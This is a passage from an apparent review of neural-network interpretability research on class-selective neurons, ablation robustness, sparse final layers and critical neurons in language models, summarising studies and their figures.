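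These small gaps can still affect a ranking, which depends only on which score is higher, and taking the median over 100 subclasses removes most of the random variation. If the scores were independent, the larger network would have the higher c1 more than 95 per cent of the time at k = 1. Real scores are not independent, so the larger network's advantage is probably less reliable, but it could still account for much of c1's coefficients of 0.81 for width and 0.69 for depth.

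The measures of whole layers, c2 and c4, offer a partial check, because widening a network doesn't increase the number of layers to choose from. On the superclass networks, their coefficients for width are 0.38 and 0.44, about half those of the neuron measures. On CIFAR-10, the coefficient for width is 0.54 for c4 and 1.00 for c3. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 classes, the gap is much smaller, at 0.91 against 1.00, so wider networks there seem to separate images within a class better.

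More images would not remove the advantage. With 500 training images in a subclass and 2,000 in the rest of its superclass, sampling error shifts a neuron's score by only about 0.025, so the best of 2,880 neurons with no real selectivity would score about 0.09. Most of the luck probably comes from the random starting weights, which make some neurons respond differently to roses and tulips before training begins. Taking a fixed percentage of each network's neurons instead of a fixed number would remove most of the advantage.

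The six hyperparameters other than width and depth don't change the number of neurons, so this problem doesn't affect them. At k = 30, averaging over only those six instead of all eight lowers the average for c1 from 0.71 to 0.70. The average for c3 stays at 0.73 on the superclass networks, and falls from 0.82 to 0.80 on the ordinary CIFAR-100 classes and from 0.84 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10. The size of the pool therefore explains very little of the overall result.

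### Recognising a class

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, studied how many of the 256 feature maps in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer are needed to recognise a class. They used pictures of objects from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, which has 20 classes, and reduced each map to its maximum value. For each class they trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 256 values by a weight and adds up the results. They ranked the maps by the size of their weights, then trained new classifiers on only the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on. The table lists how many maps some of the classes needed to reach a given share of the performance with all 256.

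| Class | Maps for 50% of full performance | Maps for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

The single map for "person" is less impressive than it looks. Performance is measured by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images of the class above all others. Even a random ranking scores roughly the share of images that belong to the class. People make up more than a third of the objects in this dataset, so a random ranking would already get much of the way to half of full performance.

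Agrawal and colleagues also tested each map on its own, looking for the equivalent of a grandmother cell. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a map that came close. Each of the other classes needed several maps, and different classes mostly relied on different maps.

Their counts measure how many maps hold enough information for a newly trained classifier. Ablation is needed to find which neurons a finished network can't do without. The counts are upper limits, because the maps with the largest weights in the full classifier are not necessarily the best small set.

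### Sparse final layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the final layer of a larger network, ResNet-50. The original layer computes the score for each class from all 2,048 neurons in the layer before it. They left those neurons unchanged and fitted the new layer with a penalty on its weights, which pushed most of the weights to exactly zero. About 20 to 30 neurons per ImageNet class were enough to keep most of the accuracy.

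They then tested both kinds of final layer using only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, and again using only the remaining neurons. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The "robust" network was trained to resist small image changes designed to cause errors. Places-10 is a set of ten kinds of scene.

| Network | Dense: all | Dense: top 10 | Dense: others | Sparse: all | Sparse: top 10 | Sparse: others |
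|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Places-10 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

With the ordinary dense layer on ImageNet, the top ten neurons alone give slightly higher accuracy than the other 2,038 combined, but neither set matches all 2,048. With the sparse layer, the top ten account for nearly all of the accuracy. Both layers take the same neurons as input, so the number needed depends partly on the layer's weights. On Places-10, the dense layer works almost as well with either set as with all the neurons, so the neurons are highly redundant.

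A few neurons per class can still add up to most of a layer. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) limited Wong and colleagues' solver to an average of five neurons per ImageNet class. The resulting layer still used 1,627 of the 2,048 neurons, and its accuracy fell to 58.0 per cent.

Their own method gives every class a different set of five neurons from a shared pool of 50. An optimiser chooses the pool and the assignments, favouring neurons whose activity correlates with their classes and avoiding neurons that resemble one another. The rest of the network then trains further so that the neurons adapt to their assignments. This raised accuracy on ImageNet to 74.2 per cent, close to the original network's 76.1 per cent. An earlier method with the same limits and further training had reached 74.3 per cent, so the exact choice of neurons matters less than letting them adapt. A network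 can therefore learn to classify nearly as well with 50 neurons, though an ordinary ResNet-50 may not work that way.

The 50 neurons are not class-selective. With 1,000 classes and five neurons each, an average neuron is used for 100 classes, and its top class accounts for less than 1 per cent of its total activation. The network identifies each class by its combination of five neurons, and 50 neurons allow more than two million such combinations. A network can therefore recognise a class with very few neurons, none of which is selective for it.

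*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing more than five neurons per class brings no significant gain on the datasets used to evaluate the method. It also reports that many of the neurons respond to unrelated things. In a network trained on both bird and car photographs, some neurons responded to both. Five neurons can therefore stand for more than five visual concepts. Splitting the neurons into separate concepts also made the ImageNet network less ambiguous. When a shortlist of labels had to contain the right one 88 per cent of the time, the split reduced the shortlist to 66 per cent of its former size. *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies the five-neuron approach to a visual foundation model, a large general-purpose network that others can adapt to particular tasks.

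### Accounting for a layer's accuracy

Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University has tried to explain a layer's accuracy by measuring what each of its filters contributes. Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, using a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. They freeze the network's weights up to a chosen layer, connect that layer directly to a new set of outputs, one per label, and train only these new connections, called the readout. The readout's accuracy shows how much of the task the network has solved by that layer. Finally, they silence every readout connection except those from one filter.

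They keep one filter active and record the average signal that images of each label send to each output. For ten labels, this gives a table of 100 numbers. They divide by the largest number, keep only the entries above a threshold, such as 0.3, and reorder the labels so the remaining entries form square blocks along the diagonal. Each block, or cluster, is a group of labels that the filter marks but doesn't tell apart. Remaining entries outside the blocks count as noise.

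In the last convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 network, each filter typically responds to one cluster of about three labels. A single filter used alone as a classifier would give every image the same label. But a strong signal from it suggests that the image belongs to one of its three labels, and other filters can narrow the choice because they group the labels differently. The layer has 512 filters, so about 150 of them respond to each label (512 × 3 / 10). Tzach and colleagues removed about 150 filters at random without reducing the network's 94 per cent accuracy, so the layer has more filters than it needs.

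With more labels, each label gets fewer filters. *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning* (Meir, Tzach and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to VGG-16 on CIFAR-100. In layer 10, each of the 512 filters marks about 2.6 clusters of two labels, or 5.2 labels in all. Each label therefore appears in about 27 filters (512 × 5.2 / 100), a count the paper calls the signal. The noise, which is the average number of filters that wrongly link images of one label to the output for another, is about 0.8. The signal is about 32 times the noise, compared with 2.6 times in layer 4, where the readout is much less accurate.

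The clusters also show which connections the readout needs. Meir and colleagues deleted every connection from a filter to a label outside its clusters, which removed 95 per cent of the 204,800 weights. After a little retraining, the readout recovered its accuracy of about 75 per cent. Each label then depended on roughly 27 filters, similar to the 20 to 30 neurons per class that Wong and colleagues found for ImageNet. This may be a coincidence, since 27 depends on the number of filters, the number of labels and the threshold.

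Meir and colleagues warn that the signal-to-noise ratio can't be used to rank different architectures. EfficientNet-B0, a more modern network, reached 86.7 per cent on CIFAR-100, but its ratio at the last stage is about 11, a third of VGG-16's. Their figures suggest that the ratio can also be a poor guide to accuracy within one network. Between layers 10 and 13 of VGG-16, it drops from 32 to about 5, while accuracy barely changes. They regard the last three layers as redundant for such small images. That may explain why accuracy doesn't rise, but not why the extra noise barely lowers it.

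### Transformers

*Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi* (Koresh, Gross and colleagues, 2025) extends the group's earlier method to transformers, using a small vision transformer with an accuracy of 81 per cent on CIFAR-100. In its last block, each neuron marks about 4.9 clusters of 2.9 labels, so each label appears in about 37 of the 256 neurons. In the pruning test, removing about 94 per cent of the readout connections according to the clusters, then briefly retraining, left an accuracy of about 77 per cent. As a control, removing the same share at random left 53 per cent. The clusters therefore identify connections that matter for accuracy, even though the signal here is only about 3.5 times the noise.

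Each block of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to combine information from different parts of the image. Koresh and colleagues found that 74 of the 100 labels had a favoured head among the four in the last block, meaning that the label appeared in that head's clusters at least twice as often as in any other head's. Labels with the same favoured head tended to be related. One head was the favoured head for 23 labels, including all five labels in each of two superclasses.

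Counting attention heads instead of neurons gives a very different answer. In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) found that a head marks about 37 labels, nearly all of them separately, and that each label appears in about 1.5 of the four heads. When they trained versions with 8, 16 and 32 smaller heads in the last block, the number of heads per label rose to 4.9. The signal-to-noise ratio fell from 277 to 11, but accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent. For a language model with 12 heads per block, *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports about 20 single-label clusters per head on a task with 64 labels, or nearly four heads per label.

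*Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026) measured how these abilities combine in the language model BERT-6, using a task with 64 labels. One neuron recognised about 4.5 labels, and 64 neurons recognised about 62. This is a weak standard, because a label counts as recognised if even one of its 70 test examples is classified correctly. The single neuron was right about 36 per cent of the time on its 4.5 labels, or about 2.5 per cent over the whole task, compared with 1.6 per cent for random guessing.

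Neurons also achieve more together than their separate results suggest. When the same model had to fill in missing words, one neuron could correctly predict 3.7 different words or word fragments on average. If 64 neurons each predicted different ones, the total would be about 240, but together they correctly predicted about 3,500. The result was almost the same whether the 64 came from one attention head or were chosen at random from the layer.

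## Does a network that leans on single neurons generalise worse?

Small image classifiers that rely on single neurons usually generalise worse. Morcos and colleagues deleted neurons at random from trained networks and found that the networks that lost accuracy fastest generally did worst on new images. Researchers can use the speed of this decline, measured on training images alone, to rank networks by test accuracy. Unlike the subclass scores, this method doesn't require selective neurons, because the deleted neurons are chosen at random.

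### Removing neurons in random order

Neuroscientists have long wanted to silence single neurons and see what fails, but this is technically difficult in a living brain (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). In an artificial network, it only requires fixing the neuron's activation at a set value. Morcos and colleagues set the activation to zero for every image, which in a convolutional network blanks a whole feature map. They ablated more and more neurons in random order, recording accuracy on the training images as they went, and repeated this with ten random orders.

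The cumulative ablation curve starts near 100 per cent accuracy, because the networks fit their training images, and ends at chance, which is 10 per cent for ten classes. The area under the curve summarises it as one number. If a network keeps its full accuracy until half its neurons are removed and then declines steadily to chance, the area is about 0.78. If it declines steadily from the start, the area is 0.55. A larger area means the network relies less on any one neuron.

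A neuron's activation can be replaced with its average value instead of zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, using the average did more damage than using zero. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that the average did slightly less damage in a few of their small fully connected networks.

### Why memorising might make a network fragile

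Morcos and colleagues give a rough argument for why a network that relies on single neurons might generalise worse. A network that memorises the label of every training image has to store more information than one that learns the pattern behind the labels, so it should use more of its capacity, and therefore more of its neurons. Deleting a random neuron is then more likely to remove something the network relies on.

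In a footnote, they also assume that memorising takes up a non-negligible share of the network's capacity. This isn't obvious, because the labels could in principle fit into a small part of the network. A random choice among ten classes takes about 3.3 bits to record, so the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images come to about 166,000 bits. The network they trained on CIFAR-10 has about 7.8 million weights, or 47 for every bit.

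A network could use its whole capacity and still work after losing many neurons if it stored every label several times. The argument therefore also requires memorised labels to have few duplicate copies.

Some evidence suggests that networks that lean on single neurons generalise worse. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels wrong. For each of 2,000 training images, half of them mislabelled, they searched for the neuron that mattered most to that image's prediction and least to the others. They set it to zero and repeated the search until the prediction changed. On average, they had to zero 5.1 neurons to change the prediction for an image with a memorised wrong label and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Changing the prediction for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy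 on other training images less than changing it for a correctly labelled one.

A memorised label therefore seems to depend on a few neurons that matter little to other images. Deleting neurons at random could break one memorised label after another, even if memorising used only a small part of the network's capacity. But Maini and colleagues chose their neurons deliberately, so we can't tell from their counts how often random deletion would break a label.

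Real networks also mix the two strategies. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, with up to 80 per cent of the training answers deliberately wrong. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights recovered nearly perfect test accuracy. Keeping some neurons and discarding others worked less well, which suggests that the rule and the memorised errors share neurons.

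### Shuffled labels and random noise

Morcos and colleagues first tested their argument on networks that had to memorise. They shuffled different fractions of the labels in three datasets and trained a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They then ablated neurons throughout the MNIST network, but only in the last three layers of the other two.

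Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. However, a network trained with a larger fraction of shuffled labels sometimes lost accuracy more slowly than one trained with a smaller fraction.

Ablation only tests neurons one by one, and a network might instead be sensitive to changes along directions that combine many neurons. To check this, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the neurons at once, scaled to how much each neuron's activation normally varied. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on shuffled labels again lost accuracy sooner. These networks also tolerate less disturbance in random directions, so "leaning on single neurons" describes their problem too narrowly. Morcos and colleagues note that this is consistent with flat networks generalising better.

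### Ranking networks trained on true labels

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of identical design on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Across all 200, a larger area under the ablation curve correlated with a lower test error. The networks fell into separate clusters, but the correlation also appeared within them.

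The networks differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training images and their learning rate. Morcos and colleagues varied the learning rate to get a wide range of test accuracies. The learning rate may therefore explain part of the correlation between robustness and accuracy, because a setting that affects both would make them correlate even if neither influenced the other.

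Another test used two networks for each of 96 hyperparameter combinations. The Spearman correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. Spearman's coefficient, like Kendall's, compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, but it tends to give higher values. If the data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 0.914 corresponds to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.75.

They then simulated choosing a setting by repeatedly drawing 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picking the one with the largest area.

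| The chosen setting was | Using the area | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| the best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| among the top 5 | 83% | 10% |
| among the top 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen model's test accuracy was only about 1 percentage point below the best available. The area is therefore a good way to avoid a bad setting, but it rarely finds the best one. The sweep varied learning rate and batch size, and the correlation was calculated across all the networks together, so a measure that only tracked one of these settings could also have done well. The granulated Kendall coefficient, which Jiang and colleagues introduced later, guards against this.

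The area can also mislead when networks differ in how many of their neurons are active. Amjad and colleagues found a layer of 250 neurons in which only about 70 were active. Deleting all the inactive neurons had a negligible effect, while deleting the active ones left the network unable to classify. About 72 per cent of random deletions in such a layer hit an inactive neuron, so the network would look robust for a reason that may be unrelated to generalisation.

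Morcos and colleagues also tried using the area to decide when to stop training. In an MNIST network, the area began to fall when the test loss diverged from the training loss, which usually means a network has started to overfit. Loss measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct answers. In a CIFAR-10 network, the Spearman correlation between area and test loss during training was −0.728. Someone without spare labelled images could stop training when the area starts to drop, though the researchers present this only as a proof of principle on simple datasets.

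### Dropout and batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons throughout training, protects a network against ablation only up to the fraction of neurons it switches off. They trained MNIST networks with dropout of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, on both true and fully shuffled labels. All of them kept nearly all their training accuracy until ablation reached the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels, which were about equally robust whatever the dropout fraction.

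Their explanation is that a memorising network can survive dropout by storing the same information in several neurons, but training does not push it to make more copies than dropout requires. Suppose a memorised label depends on ten pieces of information, each stored in three neurons, and the network loses a piece only when all three are deleted. If 20 per cent of neurons are deleted at random, all ten pieces survive 92 per cent of the time. This falls to 52 per cent with 40 per cent deleted, and to 9 per cent with 60 per cent deleted.

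Dropout made memorising harder. The networks trained on shuffled labels took longer to train and reached worse solutions as the dropout fraction rose. But dropout doesn't reliably prevent memorising. Maini and colleagues trained a network with ordinary dropout on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels wrong, and it still learned 99.5 per cent of the wrong labels.

Maini and colleagues also devised a version of dropout that confines memorising to chosen neurons. Some neurons stay active for every image, while each of the others is active only for the images assigned to it. Deleting the second group after training lowered accuracy on the wrong labels from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent and raised test accuracy from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Deleting neurons can therefore improve generalisation if those neurons hold mainly memorised labels.

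Batch normalisation had a broader effect than dropout. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation than networks trained without it. Morcos and colleagues suggest that it discourages reliance on single neurons by spreading class information over more of them. This would fit its tendency to lower class selectivity and raise mutual information, but they did not show that the spreading causes the robustness.

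*The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) examines pruning, which permanently removes parts of a network, often in several rounds as training continues. Networks that were disrupted more by pruning tended to generalise better, up to a threshold after which more disruption no longer helped. This doesn't contradict the ablation results, which concern robustness after training, because a network that is still training can adapt to the removal of its parts.

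### Perturbation response curves

Disturbing images instead of neurons can produce the same kind of curve. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) blended each training image with another, from a faint trace of the second image to an equal mix, and plotted the network's accuracy against the strength of the blend. In some versions, they blended the outputs of the network's first layer instead of the images.

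They summarised each curve with a Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. It compares the network's accumulated accuracy with that of an ideal network that never makes a mistake. If the strength of the blend, s, runs from 0 to 1 and A(s) is the accuracy at that strength, the score works out as:

Gi = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − s)(1 − A(s)) ds

The factor (1 − s) gives more weight to errors caused by slight blending. Suppose two networks both end at 50 per cent accuracy, so that a test at full strength alone could not distinguish them. The first declines steadily from 100 per cent and scores 0.17. The second drops to 50 per cent at the faintest blend, stays there, and scores 0.50.

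Schiff and colleagues used 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation, covering eight combinations of dataset and architecture. Nearly all the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly. The competition scored each predictor by conditional mutual information, which measures how much information it provides about generalisation beyond what the hyperparameters provide. The table gives scores averaged over the eight combinations, and higher is better.

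| Predictor | Average |
|---|---|
| Gi-score, blending images of the same class | 21.4 |
| Gi-score, blending images of different classes | 18.5 |
| Gi-score, same class, blending first-layer outputs | 8.3 |
| Gi-score, different classes, blending first-layer outputs | 11.5 |
| Accuracy at an equal mix only, same class | 17.5 |
| Competition winner | 21.4 |
| Gi-score combined with accuracy at an equal mix, same class | 23.6 |

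The whole curve predicted generalisation better than its end point did, and combining the two worked better still. Disturbing the images predicted generalisation better on average than disturbing the layer inside the network, although the reverse held for VGG networks when the blends mixed classes. This weakens the case for neurons as the best place to apply a disturbance, but Schiff and colleagues did not test ablation. They also tried random noise, which predicted generalisation less well than blending, so the kind of disturbance matters as well as its strength. They do not yet have a theory of why the scores work.

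### Random and targeted losses in later models

Since 2025, researchers have tested random neuron loss in other kinds of network. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, studied a network with 256 hidden neurons that learned modular addition. It first memorised its training examples and only later began to generalise, a delay known as grokking. After about 1,000 passes through the data, test accuracy had started to rise, but randomly switching off even a small share of neurons (dropout) reduced it. By about 1,500 passes, the network could lose up to 20 per cent of its neurons with little effect.

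This fits the findings of Morcos and colleagues, but the curves record test accuracy rather than training accuracy. A network that has only memorised its training examples starts near zero on such a curve, so the curve can't show how fragile the network is. The method also needs test examples, which cumulative ablation was meant to make unnecessary.

In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) applied dropout, which randomly disables units, to 19 trained transformer language models with 4 million to 355 million parameters. They found no correlation between size and robustness. Heavy dropout lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points on questions about facts in a passage, but by only 1 point on a test of common sense. The 1-point drop is little evidence of robustness, because many of the models were already close to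 guessing on that test. The factual questions used new examples, so the larger drop is not evidence about memorised training labels.

Random deletion can also miss an extreme dependence on a few neurons. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to a language model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the top neurons to zero, one by one, until the model's predictions collapsed. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 neurons. Deleting up to 1,000 random neurons from three of the largest models caused only a gradual decline. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports the same contrast in two models that handle both images and text.

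The critical neurons can be hard to find by deleting neurons at random, because those that remain can compensate for the ones deleted. One model with a billion parameters had four of them. Deleting any three raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 17.9 to at most 24.9. Deleting all four raised it to about 1.6 million. If a tenth of a model's neurons are deleted at random, the chance of losing all of a particular four is about 1 in 10,000, so a curve averaged over ten random deletion orders would almost certainly not show this jump at that point.

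The number of critical neurons doesn't appear to be a useful substitute for the area under the curve. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model and the largest both collapsed after losing three neurons, while the second largest withstood the loss of 44.

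## Does a trained network depend on its selective neurons?

A trained image classifier depends on some of its selective neurons to recognise particular classes, but removing any one of them usually has little effect on overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that a neuron's class selectivity barely predicted how much removing it would reduce accuracy. Later studies measured each class separately and found that removing neurons greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes. These studies did not fully settle whether selectivity predicts a neuron's importance, partly because many of them chose neurons by the damage their removal caused rather than by their selectivity.

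### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from networks trained on true labels and measured how much the test loss rose. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the Spearman correlation between a neuron's class selectivity index and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. Many highly selective neurons made almost no difference when removed. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Using mutual information instead of the selectivity index gave similar results.

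Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network. Part of their evidence was that batch normalisation lowers selectivity and makes networks more robust to ablation. But batch normalisation changes much else about training, so this evidence can't isolate the effect of selectivity. Morcos and colleagues also warned that studying highly selective neurons might mislead researchers about how a network works.

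### One class among 365

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that an average over all classes can hide a large effect on one. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, then set single feature maps to zero. One map in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

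The test set has 200 images per class, or 73,000 in all. A 23-point drop in accuracy on youth hostels means 46 more errors, which lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Even if the network misclassified every youth hostel, overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.27 points.

For more than half of the maps in that layer, removing the map lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some loss is inevitable in the worst-hit of 365 classes. If removing a map changed the result for 5 per cent of images, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst-hit class would still lose about 5 points by chance. Losses of over 10 points are therefore probably real, but smaller ones may be noise.

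Zhou and colleagues also reported that removing a more selective map did more damage to the class it affected most. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, put this correlation at about 0.22 and called it relatively weak. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

The index is more useful for identifying which class a neuron supports. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each map's selectivity for all 365 classes, using maps from three networks, and tested it on maps from two others. For 38 per cent of the maps, it correctly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy if the map were removed, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guessing.

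The losses also depended on how the network was trained. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced the damage that removing a single map did to its worst-hit class. Dropout on half of the fifth layer's maps reduced this damage much further in that layer but increased it in the fourth layer.

### Removing several neurons for one class

Zhou and colleagues next removed maps in sequence, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five maps lowered accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random had a negligible effect.

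Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a similar experiment on the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network, also trained on Places. They ranked the maps by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a class in the training images, then removed groups of them and tested the network on new images, which keeps chance from exaggerating the result. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the class "ski resort" and for all classes together.

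| Feature maps in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

Twenty maps were therefore nearly enough to tell ski resorts from other scenes, and the network could barely do so without them. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important maps for a class reduced average accuracy on the two-way task to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 per cent.

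More than half of the 0.7-point fall in overall accuracy must come from scenes other than ski resorts. An average fall of 0.7 points across 365 classes adds up to about 255 points of class accuracy, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them.

The four maps most important for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. These maps are selective for objects, so they can help identify several kinds of scene. Bau and colleagues found that maps that mattered to many classes matched nameable concepts better than maps that mattered to one class or none. A map could detect snow well and still have only a modest class selectivity index. Morcos and colleagues had noted that they did not test selectivity for objects.

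Both experiments selected neurons by how much damage removing them did. They show that a few neurons matter a lot to each class, but not that these are the most selective ones. A more direct test is to choose neurons by their selectivity and then remove them. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* did this with groups of face-selective neurons. The more strongly a category activated the group, the more removing the group impaired recognition of that category (a correlation of −0.61). Removing the top 1 per cent of face-selective neurons in each layer gave a similar correlation of −0.54.

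*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) similarly found that removing class-specific neurons from an audio model generally reduced accuracy on that class more than removing random neurons did. For country and pop music, accuracy improved instead.

### Why selective neurons can look harmful

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed single neurons from AlexNet and VGG-19. They used the five ImageNet photographs that the networks recognised best in each category, 5,000 in total. The table gives the Spearman correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it, alongside the earlier results. A negative value means that removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage.

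| Study | Neurons | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | MNIST network | 0.095 |
| Morcos and colleagues | CIFAR-10 networks | −0.428 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc6 | −0.43 |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet, fc7 | −0.09 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc6 | −0.32 |
| Kanda and colleagues | VGG-19, fc7 | −0.10 |

AlexNet's fc6 layer had 597 neurons with above-average selectivity whose removal improved the network's overall performance. Removing one of them typically made the network worse on the neuron's own category and better on the others. Kanda and colleagues had picked neurons whose removal lowered the total loss, so some improvement on the other categories was guaranteed. The worse performance on the neuron's own category is more informative, and it agrees with the results of Zhou and colleagues. When Kanda and colleagues removed many neurons at once, the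 network did best if it kept both selective and less selective neurons.

Sparse activity may explain part of the negative correlation. A neuron that outputs zero for most images tends to get a high selectivity index, and setting it to zero changes nothing on those images. In fc6, a direct measure of sparseness (−0.51 in AlexNet and −0.41 in VGG-19) had a stronger negative correlation with damage than the selectivity index did.

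Comparing neurons from different layers can also reverse the result. Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons in fully connected networks by their mutual information with the class, then removed them in groups. When they ranked the whole network together, removing the least informative neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. These neurons were mostly in the first layer, where they detected general features that the next layer needed. Within a single layer, removing the most informative neurons usually did the most damage.

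Both results can be true, as in this made-up example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose two neurons in the first layer carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits of information about the class, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points. Two neurons in the second layer carry 0.6 and 0.7 bits, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. In each layer the more informative neuron matters more to accuracy, but across all four neurons the less informative ones matter more.

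Amjad and colleagues also measured selectivity by how far a neuron's activity for one class differs from its overall activity. Within layers, neurons that scored highly tended to be important. The pattern was less clear in networks with batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 networks. Simpson's paradox can't explain all of the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also found a negative correlation within the early layers.

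### Redundancy

If two neurons do the same job, removing either one may have no effect. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, Amjad and colleagues found about 250 active neurons. About 100 of them were enough for full accuracy, and the network could still classify until nearly all 250 were removed. Most of these neurons would look unimportant if removed one at a time.

Conversely, neurons can be informative only in combination. Amjad and colleagues describe two neurons that are each either on or off. In their example, an image belongs to one class when exactly one neuron is on, and to another class otherwise. The two neurons together determine the class, but either one alone may give no information about it.

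Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed neurons one at a time and in pairs from an MNIST network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and an accuracy of 94.6 per cent. Removing one neuron in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, mainly because the network could no longer recognise most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points and affected mostly 1s, and removing a third lowered it by only 1.4 points. The neuron whose removal affected mostly one digit therefore mattered less to overall accuracy than the one whose removal affected several.

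Removing two neurons together could do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, which removing one neuron at a time would not reveal. For one pair, the network still classified more than half of all 6s correctly after losing either neuron alone, but misclassified them after losing both.

Redundancy is a greater problem in large networks. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed individual weights rather than whole neurons, and in large networks the changes in accuracy were close to noise. Weights that were unimportant on their own still mattered collectively. In InstructBLIP, a model that handles images and text, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* had to disable 8 to 26 per cent of the neurons in the image-processing part before the model failed to perceive objects. For dogs,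 this took 20,000 of the 239,616 neurons.

### Vision transformers

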